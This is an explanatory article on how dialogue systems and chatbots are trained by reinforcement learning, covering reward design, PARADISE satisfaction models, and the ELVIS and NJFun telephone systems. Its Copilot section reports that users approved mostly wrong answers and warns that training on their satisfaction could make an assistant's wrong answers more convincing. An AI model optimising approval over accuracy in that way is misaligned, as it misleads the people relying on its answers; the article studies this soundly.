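# Reinforcement learning and user-satisfaction objectives in dialogue systems and chatbots

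## Dialogue systems, reinforcement learning and the choice of reward

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or writing. Some book tables or look up bus times, and others only chat. The program must choose what to say at every turn, and since the late 1990s researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve that choice. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number called the reward for its actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

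Conversations have no agreed score, unlike board games, whose rules define winning. The builders of a dialogue system therefore have to choose what to reward, such as whether a caller got a restaurant table or how the caller rated the call. Training then favors any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior the builders didn't intend.

### The parts of a dialogue system

A traditional spoken dialogue system is a chain of components. The speech recognizer turns sound into words, and the language understanding component works out what the speaker is trying to do and picks out the details. The system usually stores those details in a "frame", a form with blanks called slots, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*. A frame for restaurant bookings might have slots for the restaurant, the day, the time and the number of people. If a caller asks for a table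 for four at Luigi's on Friday, the understanding component fills three slots and leaves the time blank.

The next component, the dialogue manager, keeps track of the frame and decides what to do, such as ask for the time, check that "Friday" was right, or search the booking database. The response generator puts that decision into a sentence, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. Text systems need no recognizer or synthesizer. Some newer systems replace the chain with one neural network that maps the user's words directly to a reply, a design that Gao, Galley and Li (2018) survey in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*.

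The dialogue policy is the dialogue manager's rule for choosing its next action. Early work on reinforcement learning for dialogue was mostly about this component.

Booking systems are task-oriented, meaning that people use them to get something done. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines chatbots as systems that imitate the longer, looser conversations people have with each other. Products like ChatGPT do both, which blurs the distinction, but it still matters for the choice of reward because a long conversation is a bad sign in a task-oriented system and the goal of a social chatbot. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) expected a task-completion system to need three to seven turns and a conversation with a social chatbot to last ten or more.

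### From flow charts to learned policies

For decades designers wrote dialogue policies by hand, typically as flow charts. These policies were expensive to write and broke easily. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the word error rate of speech recognizers at 15 to 30 percent in places such as cars and public spaces, so every chart needed branches for checking and correcting recognition errors. Designers also disagreed about whether a system should open with "How may I help you?" or with a narrower question whose answer is easier to recognize, and whether it should confirm every detail or only the doubtful ones.

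Experiments could settle few of these questions, because each compared only a handful of complete policies. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) counted the possible policies for NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. The designers saw two sensible actions in each of 42 situations, which gives 2^42, or more than four trillion, policies. Reinforcement learning can handle this many because it scores each action in each situation, and a single call provides evidence about several of these pairs. The designers still fixed the obvious decisions, such as greeting the caller first, and left only the choices between sensible actions to learning.

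### States, actions and expected total reward

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning in dialogue systems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Young and colleagues credit Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini with first treating dialogue management as an MDP, an idea they developed with Wieland Eckert.

The state is a summary of everything so far that bears on the next decision. A full recording of the call would qualify, but it would be useless for learning, because no two calls would ever share a state. Designers keep a few features instead. For the restaurant line these could be which slots are full, how confident the recognizer was about each, and how often the system has already asked. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as asking for the time or confirming the day. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after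 a given action. Singh and colleagues estimated them by counting: of all the times the system took this action in this state, how often did that state follow? The "Markov" part is an assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything important from earlier in the call has to be in the summary. (When the system cannot be sure what the caller said, the true state is itself hidden, and later designs worked with probabilities over states.)

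The reward is a number attached to each step. A common scheme subtracts 1 point per turn and adds 20 points if the booking succeeds. Here, a turn is one utterance by the system plus the caller's reply. A call that books a table in four turns receives a total reward of 20 − 4 = 16.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the total over a conversation, averaged over the ways callers might respond. Suppose the system has filled every slot but is only 70 percent likely to have the time right. If it books at once, the expected reward from that point is 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13. If confirming first takes an extra turn but raises the chance of a correct booking to 95 percent, the expected reward is 0.95 × 20 − 2 = 17, so confirming is better. At 97 percent confidence, where confirming would add only one percentage point, booking at once is better, with an expected reward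 of 18.4 compared with 17.6. Under this reward, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or five percentage points.

The general form of this calculation is an equation for Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the expected immediate reward, P is the transition probability, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the four-turn call has a value of about 15.5 instead of 16. Because the equation links each state to later states, a good opening question gets credit for a booking three turns later.

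None of this works for an action the system has never tried. Training therefore includes exploration, in which the system takes actions other than the one that looks best, and this can make the dialogue worse for live callers. According to Young and colleagues, the methods in use around 2013 needed about 100,000 dialogues to train a policy for a realistic system. Many researchers therefore trained on simulated users.

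### Five things to reward

Nothing in the equation restricts what R measures. Dialogue researchers have mostly used five kinds of quantity.

Task success is the obvious reward for a booking line, but measuring it requires knowing what the caller wanted. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because they assigned the task, whereas with members of the public usually nobody but the caller knows. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) gives this as a main weakness of task success as a reward.

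User ratings avoid that problem, since the system can ask the user directly. But asking interrupts people, and they may refuse. Young and colleagues also cite some evidence that paid crowd workers rate their calls inaccurately.

To avoid asking people to judge every conversation, engineers collect human judgments for a sample, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments from features of the conversation, and use it to score all later conversations. In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, the reward model was trained on calls to a bus information line, and policies trained on its scores did well on both success and satisfaction in five other domains. This result is encouraging because the model had no information about the task in any of them.

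Engagement is how much people use the system, measured in turns, minutes or return visits. It is very easy to record. In a table of typical rewards, Gao and colleagues list the number of turns per session as something to minimize for task-oriented systems and maximize for chatbots.

A hand-written reward is a formula that the designers set, like the 20-point scheme above. Young and colleagues report results with that formula, and so does *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), which cut dialogues off at 25 turns. When researchers tried to predict satisfaction from many measurements of a call, success and length were typically the strongest predictors, which is part of the case for the formula. But the weights are still a guess about people's patience. A booking completed on turn 25 scores 20 − 25 = −5, while a call abandoned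 after four turns scores −4. The formula therefore ranks a quick failure above a slow success, which is probably not what people running a restaurant booking line would choose.

### One call and one chat

Suppose a system has recorded two conversations. In one, a caller books a table in four turns and rates the call 3 out of 5. In the other, a caller chats about food and the weather for 20 turns, books nothing, and rates the call 5.

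A reward model's score depends on the data it was fitted to, so the example uses two models. The first is fitted to booking calls, in which people liked success and disliked delay: predicted rating = 2 + 2 × success − 0.05 × turns. The second is fitted to casual chats, in which people who enjoyed themselves stayed longer: predicted rating = 2 + 0.15 × turns. The figures are invented.

| Reward | 4-turn booking | 20-turn chat | Higher score |
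|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 1 | 0 | Booking |
| User rating | 3 | 5 | Chat |
| Reward model fitted to booking calls | 3.8 | 1.0 | Booking |
| Reward model fitted to casual chats | 2.6 | 5.0 | Chat |
| Engagement, in turns | 4 | 20 | Chat |
| Hand-written: 20 × success − turns | 16 | −20 | Booking |

The model fitted to booking calls predicts a rating of 1 for a conversation that its user rated 5. It was fitted only to calls in which a long conversation without a booking meant trouble. A policy trained on its scores would learn to cut such conversations short, even though this user was enjoying the chat.

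Real systems show the same sensitivity. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 28-centimeter talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, mainly to give directions. The robot had six speaking styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It learned which to use through a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning with no states, in which each choice earns its reward immediately. The program kept a running estimate of each style's success rate and of the uncertainty in that rate. It drew a random value from each estimate and used the style with the highest value, so it gradually stopped using weak styles. The researchers changed only the definition of success between rounds, and tested each definition in about 480 conversations.

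When success meant a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, the program settled on normal speed, with both concise and detailed styles. When success meant reaching a goodbye or a thank-you, normal speed with a concise style did best. When it meant at least two exchanges, the program mostly chose slow and concise or fast and detailed. The fast, detailed style succeeded in 70 of 117 conversations when the reward was for two exchanges, but in none of 8 when it was for a goodbye or a thank-you.

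Some of the other differences are small. Under the goodbye reward, three styles had success rates between 36 and 39 percent, so their order could be due to chance. The visitors also differed between the three rewards, but the robot, the six styles and the learning method stayed the same throughout, and a gap like 70 of 117 against 0 of 8 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Where human reactions enter

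Reports on dialogue systems often mention that users rated the conversations, but readers can't tell from that alone what the system learned from. Suppose the caller who booked the table answers "so-so" when the system asks for feedback. Developers can use that answer in three different ways.

A user's satisfaction rating can be the training reward. The program converts a rating of "so-so" into a number, perhaps 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

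People's answers to questions about their satisfaction can serve as training labels. Engineers gather thousands of these answers and use them to train a component, such as a classifier that picks among candidate replies or a reward model. A reward model's output serves as the reward, so the policy learns from an estimate of what people would say, and that estimate can be wrong.

User satisfaction ratings can also be used only for evaluation, while the policy learns from a different reward. NJFun asked callers to say "good", "so-so" or "bad" at the end of every call, but Singh and colleagues trained it on task completion, which they computed from the system's logs. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, did roughly the reverse, using a neural network's estimate of user satisfaction as the reward and reporting a large gain in task success. Because a system can improve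 on a measure that was not used to train it, a paper's headline result does not reliably show which reward was used.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to human judgments. It is best known for its use in large language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT. Often, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a common way to fit it assumes that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 percent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

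Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a wider family called preference fine-tuning, which includes methods that learn directly from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. People use "RLHF" loosely for several of these methods. The strict definition requires a reward model fitted to human feedback, so a telephone booking system would count if it learned from a model of its callers' ratings, even if nobody compared two calls, but not if it learned directly from the ratings.

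## PARADISE and the ELVIS email agent: training on predicted satisfaction

ELVIS (EmaiL Voice Interactive System) was a telephone system that read people their email. In 1998, researchers at AT&T trained it on a prediction of how satisfied its callers would be. Walker, Litman and colleagues had shown how to make such predictions in *PARADISE* (1997), using a method they designed for evaluating dialogue systems.

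Work on PARADISE started from a comparison that earlier researchers could not settle. Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino had tested two telephone systems for train times. One used explicit confirmation, checking details with separate questions such as "Do you want to leave from Torino?" The other included the detail in its next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and relied on the caller to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more tasks, but its calls took about twice as long. Choosing between them requires knowing how much success callers would trade for a shorter call, which PARADISE estimates from their satisfaction ratings.

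### How PARADISE scores a call

Evaluators begin with a table of the facts that the caller and the system must exchange. In the paper's simplified train timetable, the table has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, time of day (morning or evening) and departure time. Each test caller's scenario has an answer key, such as Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m. After the call, the evaluators compare the details exchanged with the key. At this stage, they don't consider how the details were exchanged. The paper's sample calls take 23 utterances with explicit confirmation and 10 with implicit confirmation, but both match the key completely.

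The measure of task success is kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of details that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when the matches are no better than chance. Correcting for chance lets us compare tasks of different difficulty, since a system that only has to tell morning from evening will be right half the time by guessing.

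Walker and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical results, roughly based on Danieli and Gerbino's, for 100 calls to each system. Each call has four details, so there are 400 to check per system. The explicit system gets 318 right, so P(A) is 0.795. P(E) is the sum of the squared proportions of each value in the keys. Milano is the departure city in 30 of the 400 details, so it contributes (30/400)², and the sum over all 14 possible values is 0.079. Kappa is therefore (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.777. The implicit system gets 236 details right and has a kappa of 0.555.

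These figures are slightly inflated because pooling the four attributes treats "morning" as a possible wrong answer to a question about cities, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. For the departure city alone, P(E) is 0.265 and the explicit system's kappa falls to 0.70. Walker and colleagues noted the problem and suggested averaging separate kappas as one remedy.

PARADISE also measures costs, which can be anything about the call that a designer would want to reduce, such as its length, the system's delays or the number of "repair" utterances that clear up a misunderstanding. The sample call with explicit confirmation contains 10 repair utterances. The one with implicit confirmation contains half of one, because the caller corrects the departure city and gives the time of day in the same sentence.

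Kappa, seconds and utterance counts are on different scales, so PARADISE normalizes each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the paper's sample the mean length is 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9, so a call of 23 utterances has a normalized length of −0.83. The performance of a call is then

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where N is the normalization, cᵢ is the i-th cost, α is the weight on task success, wᵢ is the weight on the i-th cost, and Σ adds up the weighted costs.

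The weights come from the callers. Each caller fills in a satisfaction survey, and multiple linear regression finds the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to the survey scores. For the worked example, the paper uses 16 invented callers, eight for each system, with ratings from 1 to 6. Length drops out of the regression because it is so closely correlated with repairs (0.91) that it adds little once repairs are in. What remains is

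Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

Repairs lower these callers' satisfaction about twice as much as success raises it. The sample call with explicit confirmation scores about 0.8 and the one with implicit confirmation about 1.4. Across all 16 callers, the explicit system averages −0.44 and the implicit system 0.44, although the explicit system has the higher kappa. The difference in averages falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues called it only a trend.

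The formula was attractive for training for two reasons. It can score part of a call, such as the stretch in which the system repairs a misheard city, as well as the whole call, and once the weights are known, evaluators can use it to predict satisfaction without surveying users. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that weights from one system or task would hold for another.

### What ELVIS had to decide

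Marilyn Walker suggested in her 1993 doctoral thesis that a system could learn its dialogue strategy by reinforcement learning, given a suitable reward. Task completion, callers' effort and satisfaction each seemed inadequate alone. Callers might complete their tasks but hate the endless confirmations, for instance. PARADISE offered a way to combine the three measures, and Walker, Fromer and Narayanan tried it on ELVIS in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (1998).

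ELVIS had to learn whether to lead the conversation, what to do when several messages matched a request, and how to summarize an inbox. Under "system initiative", it led by telling callers what they could say at each step, so a caller who wanted Kim's message had to say "Read", then "Sender", then "Kim". Under "mixed initiative", the caller could ask directly for the messages from Kim, and ELVIS stepped in only when there was trouble.

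The researchers had ELVIS try different options with AT&T summer interns and MIT graduate students. They estimated the value of leading or not leading from 108 dialogues and the values of the other options from 124. The values in the table below are expected performance scores, on a scale where an average call scores about 0. The values for matching messages and summaries apply after the caller has finished one of two tasks.

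| Decision | Option | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | ELVIS | 0.249 |
| | Caller, with help when needed | −0.174 |
| Several messages match | Summarize them, then read the first | 0.21 |
| | Summarize them only | 0.08 |
| | Summarize them and tell the caller how to pick one | 0.07 |
| Caller asks for a summary | ELVIS picks sender or subject | 0.162 |
| | Give both | 0.09 |
| | Ask the caller which to use | −0.03 |

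System initiative was preferred even though it made calls longer. ELVIS recognized callers' speech more accurately when it told them what to say. Its mean recognition score in these dialogues was 0.88 with system initiative and 0.72 without it, and callers were more satisfied with the system-initiative calls.

### Turning survey answers into a reward

The 1998 work stopped at these estimates. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) reported a fuller experiment that ended with a test on new callers. For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, while ELVIS chose at random among its options. On each call they had to find out two things, such as when and where a meeting would take place. Afterwards they filled in a web survey, which included questions about how easy ELVIS was to understand, whether it understood them, whether its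 pace was right, and whether they would use it regularly. The answers added up to a score between 8 and 40.

Walker's regression on these scores gave

Performance = 0.27·N(completion) + 0.54·N(recognition) − 0.09·N(interruptions) + 0.15·N(rejections)

Completion is the caller's own yes-or-no report of whether they finished the task. Walker used this instead of kappa because earlier results suggested that callers' belief in their success predicted their satisfaction better than their actual success did. A caller who wrote down the wrong meeting time and never noticed would therefore count as having completed the task. Recognition measures how much of the caller's speech ELVIS understood, and someone had to determine this by comparing the recordings with the system's logs. Interruptions are the share of utterances in which callers talked over ELVIS, and rejections are the share in which ELVIS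 told callers that it hadn't understood them.

The positive weight on rejections is odd. Taken literally, it means that callers liked being told that ELVIS had not understood them. A more likely explanation is that the recognition score already took rejections into account, so the two measures overlap and neither weight means much on its own. That does little harm in an evaluation report, but in a reward it gives a bonus to calls with more rejections, other things being equal. (The 1998 function had no such term. It was 0.21·N(completion) + 0.47·N(recognition) − 0.15·N(elapsed time).)

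To train ELVIS, Walker computed each call's performance score and used it as the only reward, given at the end of the call. She estimated the transition probabilities from the logs and solved the equation for Q(s, a) by repeated approximation, without discounting. Because she had only 219 calls, she reduced the state to four features: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, who was leading the conversation, how many tasks were finished, and whether the caller currently wanted to read or summarize. This left 18 states, which allowed 2 × 3¹², or 1,062,882, different policies.

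### The learned policy and its test

The learned policy had ELVIS lead the conversation and, when several messages matched, summarize them and start reading the first. In inbox summaries, ELVIS would give both sender and subject at the start of a call and choose one of the two later. Walker simplified this last rule for the test so that ELVIS always chose one, because outside an experiment it would have no count of the tasks a caller had finished.

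Six new people then made three calls each. Their average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training (p = 0.047), and reported completion rose from 85 to 94 percent. The calls got longer, from about 312 to 369 seconds and from 20.0 to 25.8 turns by the caller. With a hand-written reward of 20 points for success minus 1 per turn, the learned policy would have scored about −7 and the random one about −3, even though callers liked the learned policy better.

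This is encouraging but weak evidence. The 18 calls came from only six people, so they are not independent observations, and no group of callers used the old version at the same time. The comparison is also with a system that chose at random. Callers in training who got system initiative already had an average satisfaction of 28.9, so about a third of the gain could come from that choice alone. The reward doesn't explain the rest very well either. Recognition had by far the largest weight, but it was 0.81 in the test, slightly below the training average and well below the 0.88 in training calls with system initiative.

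Walker acknowledged several limits. The choice of summaries had not settled by the end of training. All the callers were beginners with small inboxes, and regular users with hundreds of messages might want different strategies. Starting to read the first message was little trouble for callers because they could interrupt, which would not be true on every system. She also conceded that an ordinary experiment could perhaps have compared the strategies at this scale, but her aim was to test whether the method worked at all.

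She also observed that the choice of reward determined what ELVIS could learn. Callers could finish their tasks with any version of ELVIS, so rewarding completion alone would have shown no difference between the strategies.

### A small reward model

ELVIS's performance function is a very small reward model in the RLHF sense. A language model's reward model takes in the full text of an answer, while this function takes in only four numbers, so two calls with the same four numbers get the same reward whatever the caller and ELVIS said. The human judgments were survey scores for single calls, not comparisons between calls.

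The policy was also small. In each state where ELVIS had a choice, it chose between two or three options that its designers had written in advance. This limited the damage a flawed reward could do, because training could not produce an utterance that nobody had planned. ELVIS was also trained only once, on a fixed set of calls, so it could not drift towards behavior that the reward function scored too highly.

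Walker could have used real satisfaction scores instead of the reward model's predictions, because callers had filled in a survey after their training calls. Singh, Kearns and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (1999) with 227 ELVIS dialogues, using each dialogue's survey score as the reward for its last turn. They also used 146 dialogues from TOOT, an AT&T system for train schedules, with a reward of 1 if the caller would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". System initiative again had a higher value than mixed initiative on both systems, so the main lesson from ELVIS did not depend on predicting satisfaction.

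ELVIS's function also could not yet score calls automatically, because one of its inputs was a survey answer and another needed hand-labeling. Walker named automatic scoring as the next step, which would let a system learn while in use.

Singh, Kearns and colleagues also found that longer calls had lower value throughout the TOOT data. In the ELVIS data, however, each stage of the task had a best length, and shorter or longer calls had lower value. The usual PARADISE function can't represent a best length because it is linear and gives length a single weight, so it can only favor shorter calls or longer ones.

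### A learned reward for a car music player

AT&T's next learning system, NJFun, went back to task completion as the reward, but other researchers took up the idea of deriving rewards from satisfaction surveys. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) did this for a music player that people could talk to while driving. They wanted to train a policy before any working system existed, so they collected their data in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine.

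Six such "wizards" searched a music database for 21 people in a driving simulator. The wizards could describe the results aloud or show them on a screen, and they often chose badly. One showed a list of 43 Björk tracks to someone who was driving. Participants rated each task on a five-point scale, and the wizards' average ratings for their use of speech and screen ranged from 1.67 to 3.5, so a system that copied them would have learned a mediocre policy.

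Rieser and Lemon instead fitted a reward function to the participants' ratings. They built simulated users from the same recordings and trained a policy against them by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second policy to imitate the average wizard. In tests with real users, the reinforcement learning policy earned almost 18 times as much reward as the imitation policy, and people rated it about 10 percent higher.

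The gap between those two figures is a reason to be careful about measuring progress by reward. A reward has no natural zero, so "18 times as much" can describe a modest improvement if the imitator's score was close to zero. The 10 percent figure reflects what users noticed, but it came from real people using a policy that had learned only from simulated ones. Rieser and Lemon also checked the reward function against real users' preferences and found it stable and accurate, so on this point their test is much stronger than the one on ELVIS.

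### How well the regressions predict satisfaction

Researchers usually report how well a PARADISE function predicts satisfaction as the share of the variance it explains. At 0 percent, the function does no better than guessing the average score for every call, and at 100 percent it predicts every score exactly. The function fitted to the invented train data explained 92 percent, a higher share than any study discussed here found with real data.

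Hajdinjak and Mihelič examined the method most closely in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006). They applied it to a telephone weather service under development at the University of Ljubljana. In one experiment, a hidden person interpreted callers' speech and chose the replies. In the other, a person still interpreted the speech, but a newly written dialogue manager chose the replies.

| Function | Data | Variance explained |
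|---|---|---|
| Train timetable | 16 invented callers | 92% |
| ELVIS, 1998 | 108 dialogues | 38% |
| ELVIS, 2000 | 73 callers | 39% |
| Weather service, human deciding | 76 callers | 58% (44% before removing outliers) |
| Weather service, program deciding | 68 callers | 26% (18% before removing outliers) |

Explaining 39 percent of the variance reduces the typical error by only about a fifth compared with guessing the average every time. The ELVIS figure is not a product of overfitting. When Walker fitted the function to 90 percent of the calls and tested it on the remaining 10 percent, it still explained 38 percent of the variance.

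For training, random error in the predictions matters less than these numbers suggest, because it averages out over many calls. The dangerous errors are those that go with a particular action. Suppose callers resented being told what to say. None of the four inputs to ELVIS's reward measures resentment directly, but system initiative improves recognition, which the function rewards heavily. The function would then overrate system initiative on every call, and more data would only make the system more confident in the wrong choice. (The survey scores give no sign that this happened with ELVIS, since callers did prefer system initiative.)

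### Do the weights carry over?

Walker had some evidence that the ELVIS function might work for other systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE's developers later collected 544 dialogues, or 42 hours of speech. The results from Ljubljana are evidence against such transfer. When a person decided how to reply, the best predictor of dissatisfaction was how often callers heard that the information they wanted was unavailable, with a weight of −0.69. When the program decided, the predictors were instead how often the system checked earlier details, how long the tasks took, and kappa. The two functions had no predictor in common, even though the service, the survey and the general kind of task were the same.

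Hajdinjak and Mihelič thought the survey was unlikely to explain such unstable results because the differences were so large. They thought the new dialogue manager had changed what bothered callers, since it more consistently steered them towards available forecasts.

If they are right, PARADISE becomes more useful for diagnosis but less reliable as a reward. A designer can learn from a change in the weights that an old complaint has gone away. But reinforcement learning deliberately changes the policy, which can make the weights out of date. A reward fitted to calls with the old policy may then penalize things that callers no longer mind. The obvious remedy is to survey callers again and refit the function after each round of training, but this gives up part of the saving that made predicted satisfaction attractive.

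Hajdinjak and Mihelič also found high correlations even between measures that seem unrelated. Regression weights become unstable when two predictors correlate at more than about 0.7, so one of the pair has to be removed. They also objected that earlier PARADISE studies had not mentioned normalizing the satisfaction scores or converting the predictions back to the survey's scale, and omitting these steps makes the predictions less accurate. This matters for forecasting survey scores, but correcting the scale would not have changed ELVIS's policy, because all the reward came at the end of a call, and stretching or shifting every final score by the same amount leaves the best policy the same.

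They also point out that speech recognition affects people's satisfaction with spoken systems so strongly that it can hide the effects of everything else, so they had a person interpret the speech in both of their experiments. This matters for ELVIS because a dialogue manager can influence recognition only indirectly, mainly by steering callers towards words that the recognizer knows. A reward that puts its largest weight on recognition therefore depends heavily on something the policy hardly controls, and it will tend to favor restrictive dialogues for as long as recognizers are poor.

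### What a satisfaction survey measures

Kate Hone and Robert Graham criticized the survey in 2000, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič took up their argument. Hone and Graham found no basis in theory or in careful experiments for PARADISE's choice of questions. They also objected to adding up the answers, which makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The survey asks about the clarity of the synthetic voice, the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the system again. A caller could find the voice clear but the system useless. High marks for the voice would then offset low marks for usefulness, and a policy trained on the total would learn a trade-off that nobody chose.

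The Ljubljana data partly support the objection. Different questions had different predictors, and some answers were almost unpredictable. In the experiment where a human decided how to reply, the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance in whether people said they would use the service in future, arguably the answer a company would care about most. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommended adding up only the questions that concern the part of the system under study. When they did this for the dialogue manager, using four questions, the variance explained rose from 26 to 46 percent in the experiment where the program decided, but only from 58 to 59 percent in the one where the human did.

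People can be satisfied with wrong answers, and choosing better questions does not solve this problem. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE to programmers' conversations with GitHub Copilot, an LLM coding assistant. The programmers had to assess a medical records program against requirements derived from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. For each requirement, they asked Copilot whether the program met it, why, and where in the code. Two experts had worked out the correct answers beforehand.

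After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 34 dialogues remained. The programmers agreed with 91 to 94 percent of the assistant's answers. But the answers matched the experts' poorly on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. They scored 0.381 on whether the program met a requirement and 0.203 on where the code was. One requirement was that the program have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed instead to a file that resets passwords, and the programmer marked "Strongly Agree".

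The researchers then fitted a PARADISE function to 32 of the dialogues, starting with 21 possible predictors, of which three remained. Longer responses and more turns spent giving information were associated with lower satisfaction, and taking the initiative was associated with higher satisfaction. Task success was not among the three, and Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues concluded that being right did not predict satisfaction.

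The regression only weakly supports that conclusion. Task success was the last predictor dropped, with p = 0.134, and a real effect could easily miss the cutoff in a sample of 32. The task success measure also reached 1.80, although kappa cannot exceed 1, so it was evidently not a plain kappa against the experts' answers. The number of information-giving turns had a correlation of 0.98 with dialogue length, so its negative weight may only mean that people disliked long sessions. The direct comparison is far more convincing, because the programmers approved of nearly everything and much of it was wrong.

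ELVIS's callers could often check their results themselves, because they could tell whether a message contained a meeting time, whereas the programmers were asking because they did not know the answer. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warned against training an assistant on their function, because this would probably make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

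## NJFun and Cobot: task success and approval at AT&T

After ELVIS, researchers at AT&T built two more systems that learned from people, using different rewards. NJFun, a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey, asked every caller for feedback but learned from logs showing whether it had searched for what the caller wanted. Cobot, a program in an online chat community, had no task to complete and learned from users' approval and disapproval.

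### What NJFun could decide

NJFun asked each caller for a type of activity, a town and a time of day, in that order and at most twice each, and then searched a database of 149 places. If it never got the town, it searched the whole state, so a caller looking for a winery might have to pick the right one from a long list.

The designers used reinforcement learning to determine how open NJFun's questions should be and whether it should confirm what it heard. It could greet callers with "How may I help you?" and listen for all three details, or tell them to name an activity and listen only for activities. When it had to repeat a question, it could also ask for one detail while listening for the others. After hearing a detail, it could ask the caller to confirm it ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on.

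NJFun used 14 variables to run a call, which was far too many for learning from a few hundred calls. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the learning program only seven features:

- whether NJFun had greeted the caller
- which detail it was working on
- how confident the recognizer was, or whether the caller had confirmed or rejected the detail
- whether it had a value for the detail
- how many times it had asked
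- whether it had listened for one detail or several
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

Only 62 combinations of these features can occur in a call. NJFun had a choice between two actions in 42 of them, which gives 2^42 possible policies. Thirty of these choices are about confirming and 12 are about how to ask. Such a small state leaves out much of the call's history. When NJFun moves on from the town to the time of day, the learning program keeps only a single yes-or-no feature about how well the earlier questions went.

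### From 311 calls to a policy

For training, 54 AT&T employees called NJFun with six assigned tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that is open in the morning. NJFun chose at random whenever more than one action was available. The designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of them would make sense to a caller. The 311 calls covered the choices fairly evenly, with 156 open greetings and 155 restrictive ones. Only eight states, all near the end of a call, came up fewer than ten times.

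Each call received a reward of 1 at the end if NJFun had searched for exactly the assigned activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise. All earlier steps received 0. The researchers could compute the reward from the logs because they had assigned the tasks. They used the average rewards and transition counts to estimate an MDP of how callers respond.

As in the earlier equation, the value Q(s, a) of an action in this MDP is the immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Singh and colleagues found that discounting made little difference, so they set γ to 1.

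The equation is circular because the value of each action depends on the values of later actions. Value iteration therefore starts with a guess for every value, such as 0. It then uses the equation to compute a new value for every state and action from the current values, and repeats this until the values barely change. The policy then picks the action with the highest value in each state.

In an example with invented numbers, NJFun has recognized "morning" with medium confidence and needs no other information. It searched immediately in 40 training calls, and 26 succeeded, for an average reward of (26 − 14) / 40 = 0.30. In 50 other calls, it confirmed first. Callers said "yes" in 35 of these, and the average reward after the search was 0.80, which is below 1 because the town or activity could still be wrong. In the other 15, callers said "no", NJFun asked again, and the average reward was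 0.20.

| Pass | Search at once | Confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62 |

After one pass, confirming has a value of zero because asking the question brings no reward. The next pass adds the reward from searches that follow a "yes". The pass after that adds the reward from calls in which NJFun has to ask again, because those calls have an extra step. Confirming ends up with about twice the value of searching immediately.

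Unlike the formula that gives 20 points for success and subtracts 1 per turn, this reward does not depend on the length of the dialogue. An unnecessary question lowers the reward only if it goes wrong, for instance because the recognizer mishears "yes", so NJFun was not trained to avoid questions merely because they were tedious.

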